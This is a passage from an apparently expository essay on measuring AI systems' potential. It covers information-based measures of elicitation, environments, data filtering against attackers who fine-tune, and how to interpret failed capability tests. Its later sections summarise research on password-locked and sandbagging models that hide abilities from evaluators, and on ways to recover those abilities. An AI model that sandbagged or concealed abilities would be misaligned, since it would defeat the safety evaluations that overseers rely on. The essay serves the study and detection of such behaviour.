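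Liu also proves that an upgrade can raise the first kind of limit and still make a system worse in practice. A model with a new tool may eventually be able to do more than its predecessor, but do less within the same budget if using the tool takes up too much of that budget.

This distinction is useful for deciding whether to give a system more time or more information, but much less useful for deciding what training does. The theory starts from the set of things a system could do, and in a dispute about a base model, nobody knows what that set contains. Liu is also concerned with computation at the time of use, when the weights stay fixed. If we extend the scheme to training, any change of weights that makes a new response available counts as a change in the system's structure, whether it took one example or a million. Uncovering an ability and creating one would then both count as structural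 changes.

### Counting the information in the exercises

Another approach is to measure how much the training had to supply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2, the answer costs one bit; at 1/4 it costs two bits, and so on. The evaluator goes through the exercises in order, notes what each answer costs before the model trains on it, and adds up the costs. The evaluator then subtracts what the same number of new exercises would cost the finished model:

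$$EDL = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n) - n L$$

ℓ₁ is the code length of the first answer, n is the number of exercises, and L is the finished model's average code length for answers to exercises it has not seen. The difference, called the excess description length (EDL), estimates how much generally useful information the model learned from the answers. Memorising them doesn't raise the estimate, because it leaves L unchanged.

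Suppose two models both need 3 bits per answer at first and 0.5 bits after 1,000 exercises. The first model stays at 3 bits for ten exercises, then drops to 0.5 and stays there, so its answers take 30 + 495 = 525 bits. The finished model would need 500 bits for 1,000 new exercises, and the difference, 25 bits, is the EDL. The second model improves steadily, averaging 1.75 bits per answer. Its answers take 1,750 bits, so its EDL is 1,250 bits. Both models end with the same score, but the second needed 50 times as much information to reach it.

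We can also stop the training early and see how much each exercise contributed on average.

| Exercises used | EDL per exercise, sudden improvement | EDL per exercise, steady improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 bits | 0.0125 bits |
| 100 | 0.25 bits | 0.125 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.025 bits | 1.25 bits |

Donoway and colleagues associate the falling pattern with elicitation, where a few examples show the model which of its abilities to use and the rest add little. They associate a rising pattern with teaching, where later exercises build on earlier ones. They also expect the total, relative to the improvement, to be small in elicitation and large in teaching.

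### Simple cases that test the measure

Donoway and colleagues test the idea on several simplified models of learning. If the answers to the exercises are random, a model may memorise them all, but it gets no better at new ones and the EDL is about zero. Researchers can check any real measurement against this result.

In another case, the learner is choosing among many possible rules, and one well-chosen example eliminates all but one of them. This is how a single solved exercise could bring out a broad ability. Donoway and colleagues make one mistake in this explanation, which is to claim that a label with little uncertainty of its own can, on average, carry far more information about the rule. A yes-or-no answer that picks out one rule in 1,024 removes 10 bits of uncertainty, but that answer is correspondingly rare, and the average over both answers never exceeds one bit.

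One model of teaching treats a subject as a set of separate items that the learner has to meet before it can generalise. If Latin had 50 endings and each exercise contained one at random, it would take about 225 exercises on average to see them all. The gain per exercise rises as the set nears completion and falls afterwards. Coverage also matters in the test, because a rule that saves one bit on each question it applies to, but applies to only a tenth of new questions, saves an average of 0.1 bits per question.

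The last case concerns format. A model that has never seen the Latin test may first learn to answer in one word, and only then learn any grammar. The early exercises would make teaching look like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the words that contain the answer. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in reinforcement learning. When they accepted a correct answer in any box the model had drawn, not just the expected one, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attributed part of the gain from short training to better presentation of answers.

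### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues also summarise a companion paper that measured EDL on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Elicitation and teaching each produced the expected pattern, and scrambling the answers brought the EDL close to zero.

The most informative result came after the researchers taught a model multiplication in its usual notation, so they knew the ability was present. Training the model on a related task had previously looked like teaching a new ability, but now it looked like eliciting an existing one, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

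They also fine-tuned models by adjusting only a small number of weights. This became noticeably worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per adjustable weight in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. With a million adjustable weights, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. These thresholds may not carry over to other models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which measures how much such small sets of weights can store, warns that this capacity may depend on the base model, and that how much of it a real dataset uses depends on the data and the training method.

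*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance gap the researchers were trying to close. At 32 bits each, 100 weights can hold no more than 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 letters of ordinary computer text. A Latin grammar wouldn't fit in that space, so if training 100 weights produced most of the Latin model's improvement, we could be fairly sure that the model already had the grammar.

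Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for training on correct answers, so it can't yet settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, where the model receives a reward or penalty instead. The EDL measured also depends on the training procedure, so evaluators should compare two models only if they trained both in the same way.

### A matter of degree

If we measure the information that training supplies, uncovering an ability and creating one differ in degree, with no threshold between 25 bits and 1,250 where one becomes the other. The pre-taught model fits this view, since it needed less information when it already had part of what the task required.

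The earlier warning about lottery numbers, which a model can learn from very little training, also applies to bits. The winning numbers in a lottery that draws six balls from 49 contain about 24 bits, but they improve the answer to only one question. When 25 bits improve the answers to thousands of different questions about Latin, those bits are too few to contain the answers, so most of the answers must have come from the model.

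To settle the case of the Latin model, we would want a second model with the same design and training, but with all Latin removed from its original training text. The engineers would give both models the same exercises in the same order, in sets of 10, 100 and 1,000, and test them on endings and constructions that the exercises left out. As a check, they would repeat the training with scrambled answers. If the original model needed 25 bits to reach 80% and the model without Latin needed 1,250, most of the ability was there before the exercises. If both needed about 1,250, the models learned it from the exercises. If the original needed 600, it already had part of the grammar, and a report could give both models' numbers.

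For reinforcement learning, the engineers would give the base model new problems with answers that are hard to guess, and far more than 256 attempts at each. They would also try better prompts, in case the model was failing for lack of a hint. Then they would train several copies without any outside solutions and test them on the problems the base model had never solved. Even after 10,000 failures in a row, the base model's true success rate could be up to about 0.03%, so this experiment could not prove that it lacked the ability. The experiment could show that training had raised the success rate from less than 0.03% to, say, 20%. A user who can make only ten attempts would then have an 89% chance of success, where failure had been almost certain before training.

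## Whether potential belongs to the system or to its surroundings

If training raises a model's success rate from almost zero to 20%, the improvement may be due more to the training than to the model. The same training might have taken another model just as far. A score for potential can describe an agent, its teacher, its data or its tools, and someone who buys the agent may not get the teacher, data or tools.

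### The potential of environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe apply the idea of potential to environments as well as to machines. An environment has a high potential for an ability if the agents placed in it tend to develop that ability, as a good school does for reading. We can express this by turning round the earlier formula for a machine's potential. Like that formula, this one is a reconstruction:

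$$\text{potential of } e \text{ at time } t = P(\text{ability} \geq \theta \text{ by time } t \mid A \sim Q)$$

Here e is a fixed environment, θ is the level of ability required, and A is an agent drawn from a distribution Q of agents. The table below gives invented figures for the chance that each of three agents will reach 80% on the Latin test within a week. The last row averages the three, assuming each agent is equally likely.

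| | Textbook exercises | Latin literature | A programmer who may install a Latin program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Latin model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A second model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| An office computer | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The environment's potential | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

With the programmer, all three agents have the same 0.9 chance of success, which therefore reflects only the programmer. With the exercises, the agents' chances range from 0 to 0.9, and the differences must come from the agents because everything else is the same. An evaluator can therefore find out what an agent contributes by changing the agent and keeping the environment fixed, and what an environment contributes by doing the reverse.

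An environment's potential depends on which agents we choose, just as an agent's potential depends on which environments we choose. If we leave out the office computer, the potential of the exercises rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the exercises are unchanged.

We also can't divide the Latin model's 0.9 into a part that belongs to the model and a part that belongs to the exercises. The Latin model does better than the second model with exercises and worse with literature, so which model is better depends on how they are taught. The psychologist Donald Hebb made this point by comparing heredity and upbringing to the length and width of a field, neither of which contributes more to its area. But if several fields are equally wide, the differences in their areas come entirely from length. Similarly, a company that trains ten models with one set of exercises will attribute all the differences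 in its results to the models, while a company that trains one model with ten sets will attribute them to the exercises, and both may be right about their own results.

### Surroundings that contain other agents

Other agents can be the most important part of an agent's surroundings. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) object in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that weighting environments by simplicity makes other agents extremely rare. They cite experiments in which chimpanzees and human children performed similarly on problems about space, quantity and causality, but the children did better on social problems. An evaluation in which almost no environments contained other agents would miss most of this difference.

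Their alternative is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It starts with a simple environment containing several agents, each of which receives rewards between −1 and 1. At every step, an agent may die and a new one take its place. One possible rule for the chance of dying is:

$$d(R) = \delta\,\frac{1 - R}{2} + \varepsilon$$

R is the agent's average reward so far, and δ and ε are small constants. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with an average reward of 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and an agent with an average of −1 has an 11% chance. Over 20 steps, the first agent has about an 82% chance of surviving and the second about 10%. The environment can also change at any step, which favours agents that adapt to one another over agents that specialise in one place.

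As the process continues, the surviving agents become more capable, so each new agent enters more demanding surroundings. The surroundings at step 10,000 therefore test different abilities from the surroundings at step 10, and may develop different ones, even if the same rules apply.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that nobody can compute this distribution exactly and that it leaves many choices open, such as the number of agents and their chance of dying. They suggest approximating it in stages. Evaluators would test a group of agents, keep those that reach a certain level, and use them as the other agents in the next test. This is more practical, but an agent's result would then depend on which agents happened to pass the previous stage.

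### Tools and the boundary of the system

Evaluators also have to decide which tools count as part of the system. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through speech-generating equipment. A conventional intelligence test would have put him at a severe disadvantage, but concluding that he lacked intelligence would have been absurd. The paper discusses tests that evaluators could give to very different subjects by adapting the interface to each.

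In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo goes further and recommends testing people with the tools they normally use. Many mathematics exams allow calculators, and almost nobody now writes without a spelling checker. He acknowledges that people remember fewer facts when they can look everything up, but thinks we should consider a person with such tools more capable overall.

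Hawking's equipment would not have let another person produce his physics, whereas a navigation app can give almost anyone a good route through an unfamiliar city. An evaluator could check how much a tool contributes by giving it to several agents. If they all reach about the same level, the tool probably accounts for most of their performance. If their results still differ greatly, the tool has mainly let them use their own abilities. For the Latin model, a searchable dictionary would probably fall between these cases, since it supplies the meanings of words but leaves the model to work out the sentence.

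### Raising chicks and machines in matched environments

Comparisons between animals and machines usually vary both the learner and its experience. The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues have tried to separate the two by raising newborn chicks in controlled surroundings and giving artificial systems matching visual experience.

Chicks suit this work because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care, as *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The eggs hatch in darkness, and the researchers then put each chick alone into a chamber with screens on two of its walls. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes white plastic chambers, 66 centimetres long and 42 wide, that contained no solid objects. The researchers fed the chicks grain because a heap of grain has no fixed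 shape. They wore night-vision goggles and carried the chicks to the chambers in the dark so that the chicks would see nothing on the way.

In the object recognition experiment, each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object, which it saw from a limited range of angles. Newborn chicks imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life, which means they become attached to it and prefer to stay near it. The researchers used this preference to test recognition in the second week. They showed the familiar object from a new angle on one screen and a different object on the other, and cameras recorded where the chick spent its time. The chicks recognised their object across large changes in its appearance.

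For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Wood's group built a virtual copy of the chamber with video game software. They recorded what an agent would see as it moved around and used these images to train vision transformers, a common type of neural network for processing images. The networks learned without labels, using the order of the images, since views close together in time usually show the same thing. They also succeeded at the chicks' recognition tasks.

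This changes the comparison between chicks and machines. In 2021, Wood's group contrasted chicks, which learned from one object, with machines that typically needed thousands to millions of labelled images. But a chick learning from one object still receives about 3 million images in a week, assuming it is awake for 12 hours a day and we count ten images a second. Much of the apparent difference in potential may have come from the kind of experience the machines received rather than the way they learned.

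Other experiments varied the chicks' surroundings. In 2018, Samantha and Justin Wood reported that chicks raised with a smoothly moving object recognised it better from new angles than chicks raised with an object whose appearance changed abruptly. In the terms used above, the environment with smooth motion had a higher potential for object recognition in newborn chicks.

Some abilities depended much less on the environment. In the 2024 object permanence study, eight chicks grew up in a virtual world where objects never passed behind one another, yet they behaved as though hidden objects continued to exist. Eight others repeatedly saw objects disappear in one place and reappear in another, which real objects don't do, and they too behaved like chicks with ordinary experience. The sample was small, but the second group's result is striking because their experience contradicted what they seemed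 to believe. A network trained only to predict the images they saw would probably have learned to expect hidden objects to reappear somewhere else.

The networks and the chicks had similar visual experience but very different histories before the experiment. A chick hatches with a brain shaped by evolution and by weeks of development in the egg, while a network starts with random weights in an architecture designed by engineers. The chick also chooses where to walk and therefore what it sees next, whereas the network learned from prerecorded images. The network could go through the same images many times, which a chick cannot do.

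The tests also differed. A chick showed that it recognised an object by staying near it. To test a network, the researchers used labelled examples to train a simple classifier on its internal representations. The match is good evidence that the visual experience in the chamber was sufficient for both chicks and networks, but weaker evidence that they learn equally efficiently, because the networks got extra help in expressing what they had learned.

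### Networks that become worse at learning

A network's internal state can change how much it gains from its surroundings. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in "Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning" (*Nature*, 2024), where plasticity means the capacity to keep learning. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two categories of photograph apart. The network kept its learned weights from each task when it started the next.

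On an early task, the network reached 89% accuracy. By the 2,000th, it reached only 77%, about the same as a linear network, which is too simple to learn complicated patterns. The researchers had chosen the pairs of categories at random, so later tasks were no harder on average. They also measured accuracy on the task the network had just learned, so the decline did not come from forgetting earlier ones.

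A fresh network with the same architecture would have learned the 2,000th task about as well as the original learned its first ones. The two networks would differ only in their training history. This is strong evidence that potential depends partly on the system's present state, a question the theorem on universality probability left open.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the ageing networks had stopped responding to any input, while the remaining weights had grown large. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is a small change to the standard training method. As training continues, it gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least useful units, which restores some of the variety the network had at the start. Networks trained this way kept learning throughout the series.

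It's less clear how far this applies to large language models, which are not usually trained on thousands of unrelated tasks. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported a possibly related effect in "Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" (2025). They compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of original training. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version with more training did over 2% worse on several standard tests. Springer and colleagues argue that longer training makes a model's abilities more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning does more damage. If so, the problem is partly the loss of old abilities, whereas the networks in the *Nature* study had trouble acquiring new ones.

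Extensive training still raises a language model's potential for most purposes. Few engineers would train a model on Latin from random weights when they could start with one already trained on Italian.

### Lowering potential by filtering the data

A developer can also try to reduce a model's potential for a particular ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by removing text from the training data. They wanted to know whether a developer could release a model's weights publicly without making it easy for users to bring out dangerous knowledge of biology.

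To find the relevant text, the researchers first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. A small language model then classified documents with at least two such terms as concerning or not. Over 90% of documents passed the blocklist check and skipped the second step, so the whole process used less than 1% of the computation for training. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every document that failed the blocklist check, about 8% of the main training set.

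They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models' knowledge with four-choice questions about biology, a harmless substitute for questions about weapons. The unfiltered model got about half of these right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models did much worse but showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

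The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. One reason may be that they leave the knowledge in the model and only make it harder to use, so further training can quickly bring it back. A filtered model never learned most of the knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it.

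Although 300 million tokens is a large amount for an attacker, it is only about one 1,800th of the text used to train the model. An attacker could train on roughly 600 times as much before reaching the European Union's one-third threshold for modified models. The experiment therefore shows that filtering lowered the model's potential within a certain development budget, but not what a larger budget would achieve.

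Filtering probably also works differently from a loss of plasticity. The networks in Dohare and colleagues' study became worse at learning new tasks in general. The filtered models may learn biology as fast as any other model of their size, but they have more to learn because they start without the background knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had retrieved it. A model could thus gain an ability from its surroundings without any change to its weights. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, gave some additional protection in this case. But none of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved information.

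This result makes it hard to treat the filtered model's low potential as a property of its weights. Filtering changed the weights and made one route to the ability much longer. But it did little to close the other, because that route depends on the model's general ability to read and reason, which the researchers had deliberately preserved.

### Reporting a table instead of one number

An evaluator can report results for several combinations of environment and budget instead of assigning potential to either the system or its surroundings. The next table adds a one-day budget and a third, weaker model to the earlier Latin example. Each figure is again the chance of reaching 80%.

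| Environment | Budget | The Latin model | The second model | The third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises | One day | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Textbook exercises | One week | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Latin literature | One day | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Latin literature | One week | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Chollet holds that a measure of intelligence should let us compare two systems with each other and with humans. This table lets us make some comparisons but not others. The third model comes last in every row, so it has the least potential of the three however we weight the rows. The Latin model and the second model each lead in two rows, so we can't rank them without deciding which conditions matter, as with the two agents that learned Latin in different environments.

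The table does show what the decision depends on. Suppose a buyer can afford a week of training and expects to use textbook exercises with probability w and literature otherwise. The Latin model is the better choice if:

$$0.9w + 0.4(1 - w) > 0.6$$

This is true when w is more than 0.4. With only a day of training, the Latin model is better when w is more than 0.25. Two buyers can therefore agree on every figure but choose different models, and each can see what would change their mind.

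Some purposes don't require probabilities for the environments. A regulator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve in a week would look at each model's best result, which is 0.9 for the Latin model and 0.6 for the second model. A school that can't control its teaching materials might prefer the second model, because its worst result after a week is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the Latin model.

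A longer table gives a more complete account but produces fewer clear rankings. If each row were an independent coin toss between two equally good systems, one of them would lead in all four rows one time in eight, but in all ten rows of a longer table only one time in 512. In practice, a system that learns quickly from exercises will often learn quickly from other materials too, so clear rankings should be more common than this, especially between systems of very different quality.

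The amount of training is harder to avoid. With 100 copies per environment, as in the earlier estimate, filling in one model's column would take 200 weeks of training and leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.6, but not 0.6 from 0.5. An evaluator with limited resources would do better to measure a few important combinations well than to fill a large table with guesses.

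Choosing which combinations to test can matter more than measuring each one precisely. If O'Brien and colleagues had tested their filtered models only with additional training, the models would have looked well protected. Testing with retrieved information reveals one weakness, and testing with retrieval and training together reveals another that their additional safeguards did not remove.

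## What a failed test shows about potential

One genuine success shows that a system can reach an ability with the help it had. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as a lower bound, because the system can do at least that much, though perhaps not in a different context. A failed task does not set an upper bound. When extra training on the filtered biology models failed, for example, it showed only that this attempt did not reach the ability.

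This asymmetry hardly matters to the publisher with a frozen model, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to conclude that a system could not learn to do something because it did not do it when tested.

### Too little effort, the wrong method or no ability

Suppose the Latin model fails to translate any of 30 passages of verse. Perhaps the engineers made too little effort, and the model would have succeeded with 500 attempts or another week of training. Perhaps they used the wrong method, and a different prompt would work where no number of attempts with this one would. Or perhaps the model lacks the ability to translate verse and could not acquire it within the budget.

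More of the same effort would reveal the first problem, and a change of method would reveal the second. Showing that the potential is really absent is much harder, because the engineers can always try something else. Occasionally the system's design is enough to show it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture and training data show that it can't process audio. But this applies only to GPT-2 by itself. If someone connects it to a program that transcribes speech, the combined system can respond to a recording.

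Tests can also be too insensitive. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models evaluators whose tests detect only a tenth of the dangers above a certain level, perhaps because they could not afford to design new ones. As a system improves beyond that level, they underestimate its ability more and more.

### What repetition can establish

Repeated failures do limit the success rate of the method that failed. The 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

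$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 30 failures it gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. The last column of the table shows the chance that a user would succeed at least once in 100 further attempts if the true success rate equaled the bound.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts |
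|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The bound applies only to attempts of the same kind, with the same model, prompt and tools, on questions from the same source. The attempts must also be independent. If the model always chooses its most likely next word, 30 attempts at one passage will produce the same translation 30 times, which counts as one attempt. A model may also perform worse when it recognises a test, and repeating the test will not correct for that. Failures with one prompt also place no limit on the success rate with another, so a model that has failed a million times might succeed every time with a prompt nobody has tried.

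Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a negative finding as a statistical test against a threshold. To conclude at 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, an evaluator who allows no successes needs 299 failures in a row. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row, so the evaluator would usually fail to confirm a true claim. Running more attempts and allowing a few successes would help. They also propose checking results as they arrive, which takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. They found that several widely cited negative findings used too few attempts to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

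### Models that hide a known ability

When an ordinary model fails a test, researchers don't know whether it has the ability, so they can't judge the method they used to look for it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models with a known ability. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could measure the model's full ability with the password, and then tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning without it.

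Researchers used passwords to lock models' abilities in programming, maths, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion weights gave answers like those of a model with 1 billion unless it was given the password. A fifth, artificial task required small models to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. The multiple-choice test required a few hundred solved questions, probably because one letter contains much less information than a whole program. Solutions from one branch of maths also restored performance in the others. Even when the researchers had locked different subjects with different passwords, training on one subject often unlocked the rest.

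Recovery was weaker when the solutions were poor. After fine-tuning on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but remained well below their performance with the password, however many solutions the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used solutions from an earlier Claude model. The problem would be worse for a model that is better at a task than any human expert, since nobody could write solutions at its level.

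The experiments also tested reinforcement learning, for cases where an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't supply one. This worked when the locked model sometimes answered correctly. In maths, the locked model imitated a very weak model and seldom produced a correct solution to reward, so training recovered little of its hidden ability. When the locked model produced only random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

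In the artificial task, models that had hidden their ability since the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned to hide it later. This is a reason for caution about the main results, which came from adding the lock to a finished model. A password may create a simple rule that is easy to remove, whereas an ability that goes unused for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained most of the models to be especially good at the hidden task, which probably made the ability easier to find.

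### When the choice of method decides the result

Later experiments made the search more realistic by hiding which models had locks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (concealed an ability during tests) unless given a password. Another team had to identify which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

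Training worked much better than this suggests. Training on one correct solution from the test in question restored full performance in every locked model. Solutions from tests on which the model was not underperforming did not, and Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on unlocked subjects did little. But ordinary models sometimes improved too, so a higher score after training did not show that a model had been hiding anything. The same ambiguity arises in distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

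Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried altering a model's internal activity as it runs, a method that earlier researchers had found ineffective. They recorded this activity when the model answered well and when it answered badly, and found the direction in which the two differed. They then set the activity to the value it had when the model answered well, whereas earlier attempts had pushed it some way in such a direction. This recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance on eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weights, another established method, failed on all eleven.

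A detailed test on one model explains why a weaker intervention had failed. As the researchers moved the value from its locked setting towards its unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for about half the distance and then rose sharply, so an evaluator who stopped before the rise would have seen no sign of progress. The method requires examples of the model performing well. The researchers could produce these with the password, but an evaluator in a real case would have to find some first.

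Fine-tuning does not always succeed either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on two password-locked Mistral models. The paper's own method adjusts a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between words. It selects the heads whose links with related heads weaken most when the model underperforms. The table gives each model's accuracy without the password.

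| Method | Base model | Model trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |

Here a simple prompt worked about as well as anything else, although prompting had been unreliable in Taylor and colleagues' game. Results from full fine-tuning of the base model also varied by about 17 points between runs. The number and choice of training examples may explain some of the difference from the earlier studies. But a team that relied on one fine-tuning run could easily have concluded that these models lacked an ability they had.

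### What would strengthen a negative finding

Since no single method is reliable, an evaluator who reports a failure should say how much effort went into drawing out the ability. "Five people could not get the model to translate verse in two weeks with 1,000 examples" is more informative than "we could not get the model to translate verse" because it states the development budget. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the companies' reports on chemistry and biology tests gave a well-developed list of the conditions used to draw out performance.

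The evaluator should also plot performance against effort. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test stopped too early. If it has been flat for a long time, more of the same effort will probably add little. But a flat curve doesn't rule out further gains, since a stronger intervention of the same kind produced a sudden rise in the experiment by Le and colleagues.

Using several independent teams can reduce the risk of missing an ability because of a poor choice of method. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding a hidden ability, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. But if they all use the same prompts and scaffold, they may all miss it for the same reason, and the chance of that stays close to 50%. Teams therefore need enough access to use different methods. In the gpt-oss study, for instance, outside reviewers could criticise OpenAI's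 fine-tuning but did not repeat it.

A positive control tests the search itself. The evaluator applies the same methods to a model that is known to have the ability but does not show it, such as a password-locked one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why this matters so much. She writes about harmful outputs, but her formula applies equally to abilities:

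$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}$$

A failed search changes the odds that an ability is present by a factor that depends on q₁, the chance that the search succeeds when the ability is present, and q₀, the chance of a false alarm when it is absent. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed search reduces the probability from 50% to 10%. If q₁ is only 0.2 and q₀ is unchanged, the failure is very weak evidence of absence, and the probability falls only to 47%.

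A team can estimate q₁ with positive controls, but it needs more than a few. If it finds the hidden ability in ten out of ten locked models, it can be 95% confident only that its success rate on such models is above 74%, by the same calculation that gave the upper bounds for repeated failures. The estimate will also be too high if passwords are easier to defeat than whatever is hiding the ability in the model under test.

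Finally, the evaluator should decide beforehand which results would count against the negative conclusion. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises OpenAI for not doing this with its model o3. The model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not explain how it concluded that o3 was below its threshold for dangerous ability.

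### METR's negative finding on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

A report from late 2025 shows how far a careful evaluator can meet these standards. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, posed little risk of making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or of acquiring money and computers, evading shutdown and keeping itself running. METR extended this conclusion to models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, provided progress stayed on trend.

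The argument relies on tasks the model failed. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In a deliberately pessimistic projection, it reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considers even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger, partly because models tend to do worse in real work than on METR's tasks.

METR allowed 32 million tokens for each attempt, its highest limit until then, and plotted the time horizon against the number of tokens used. The time horizon improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so the failures probably weren't due to too little computation.

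The evidence on method is less complete. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which gave a horizon of under an hour, and a simple scaffold that compresses long histories. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, though the comparisons used somewhat different tasks. These results make it less likely that METR chose a bad scaffold, but horizons differed nearly threefold between scaffolds, so a better one might matter a lot. The checks covered scaffolds, token budgets and scoring, but did not change the model's weights. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that training had not suppressed relevant abilities, and did not verify this independently.

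METR checked whether its tasks could register a better performance by combining the best result that any model had achieved on each task into an imaginary "composite" agent, whose horizon was about 10 hours. This shows that the low score did not come from a ceiling in the test. It is not a positive control on METR's ability to find a hidden skill, though, because METR built the composite from successful results it already had.

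The report also does not provide independent confirmation. One organisation did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

The conclusion about the existing model is still fairly strong because its margin for error is large. METR would have had to underestimate the model's horizon more than sevenfold for the true value to exceed 20 hours. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate only to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it only to 3 hours 50 minutes. The forecast had a smaller margin, because by February 2026 METR already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.6. That was close to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI in April 2026.

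OpenAI could have supplied the missing positive control by training a copy of the model to hide its programming ability unless given a password, then giving METR the copy without the password. If METR had recovered a time horizon of nearly three hours from that copy, its failure to get more from the original would have been much better evidence that the original had no greater ability.
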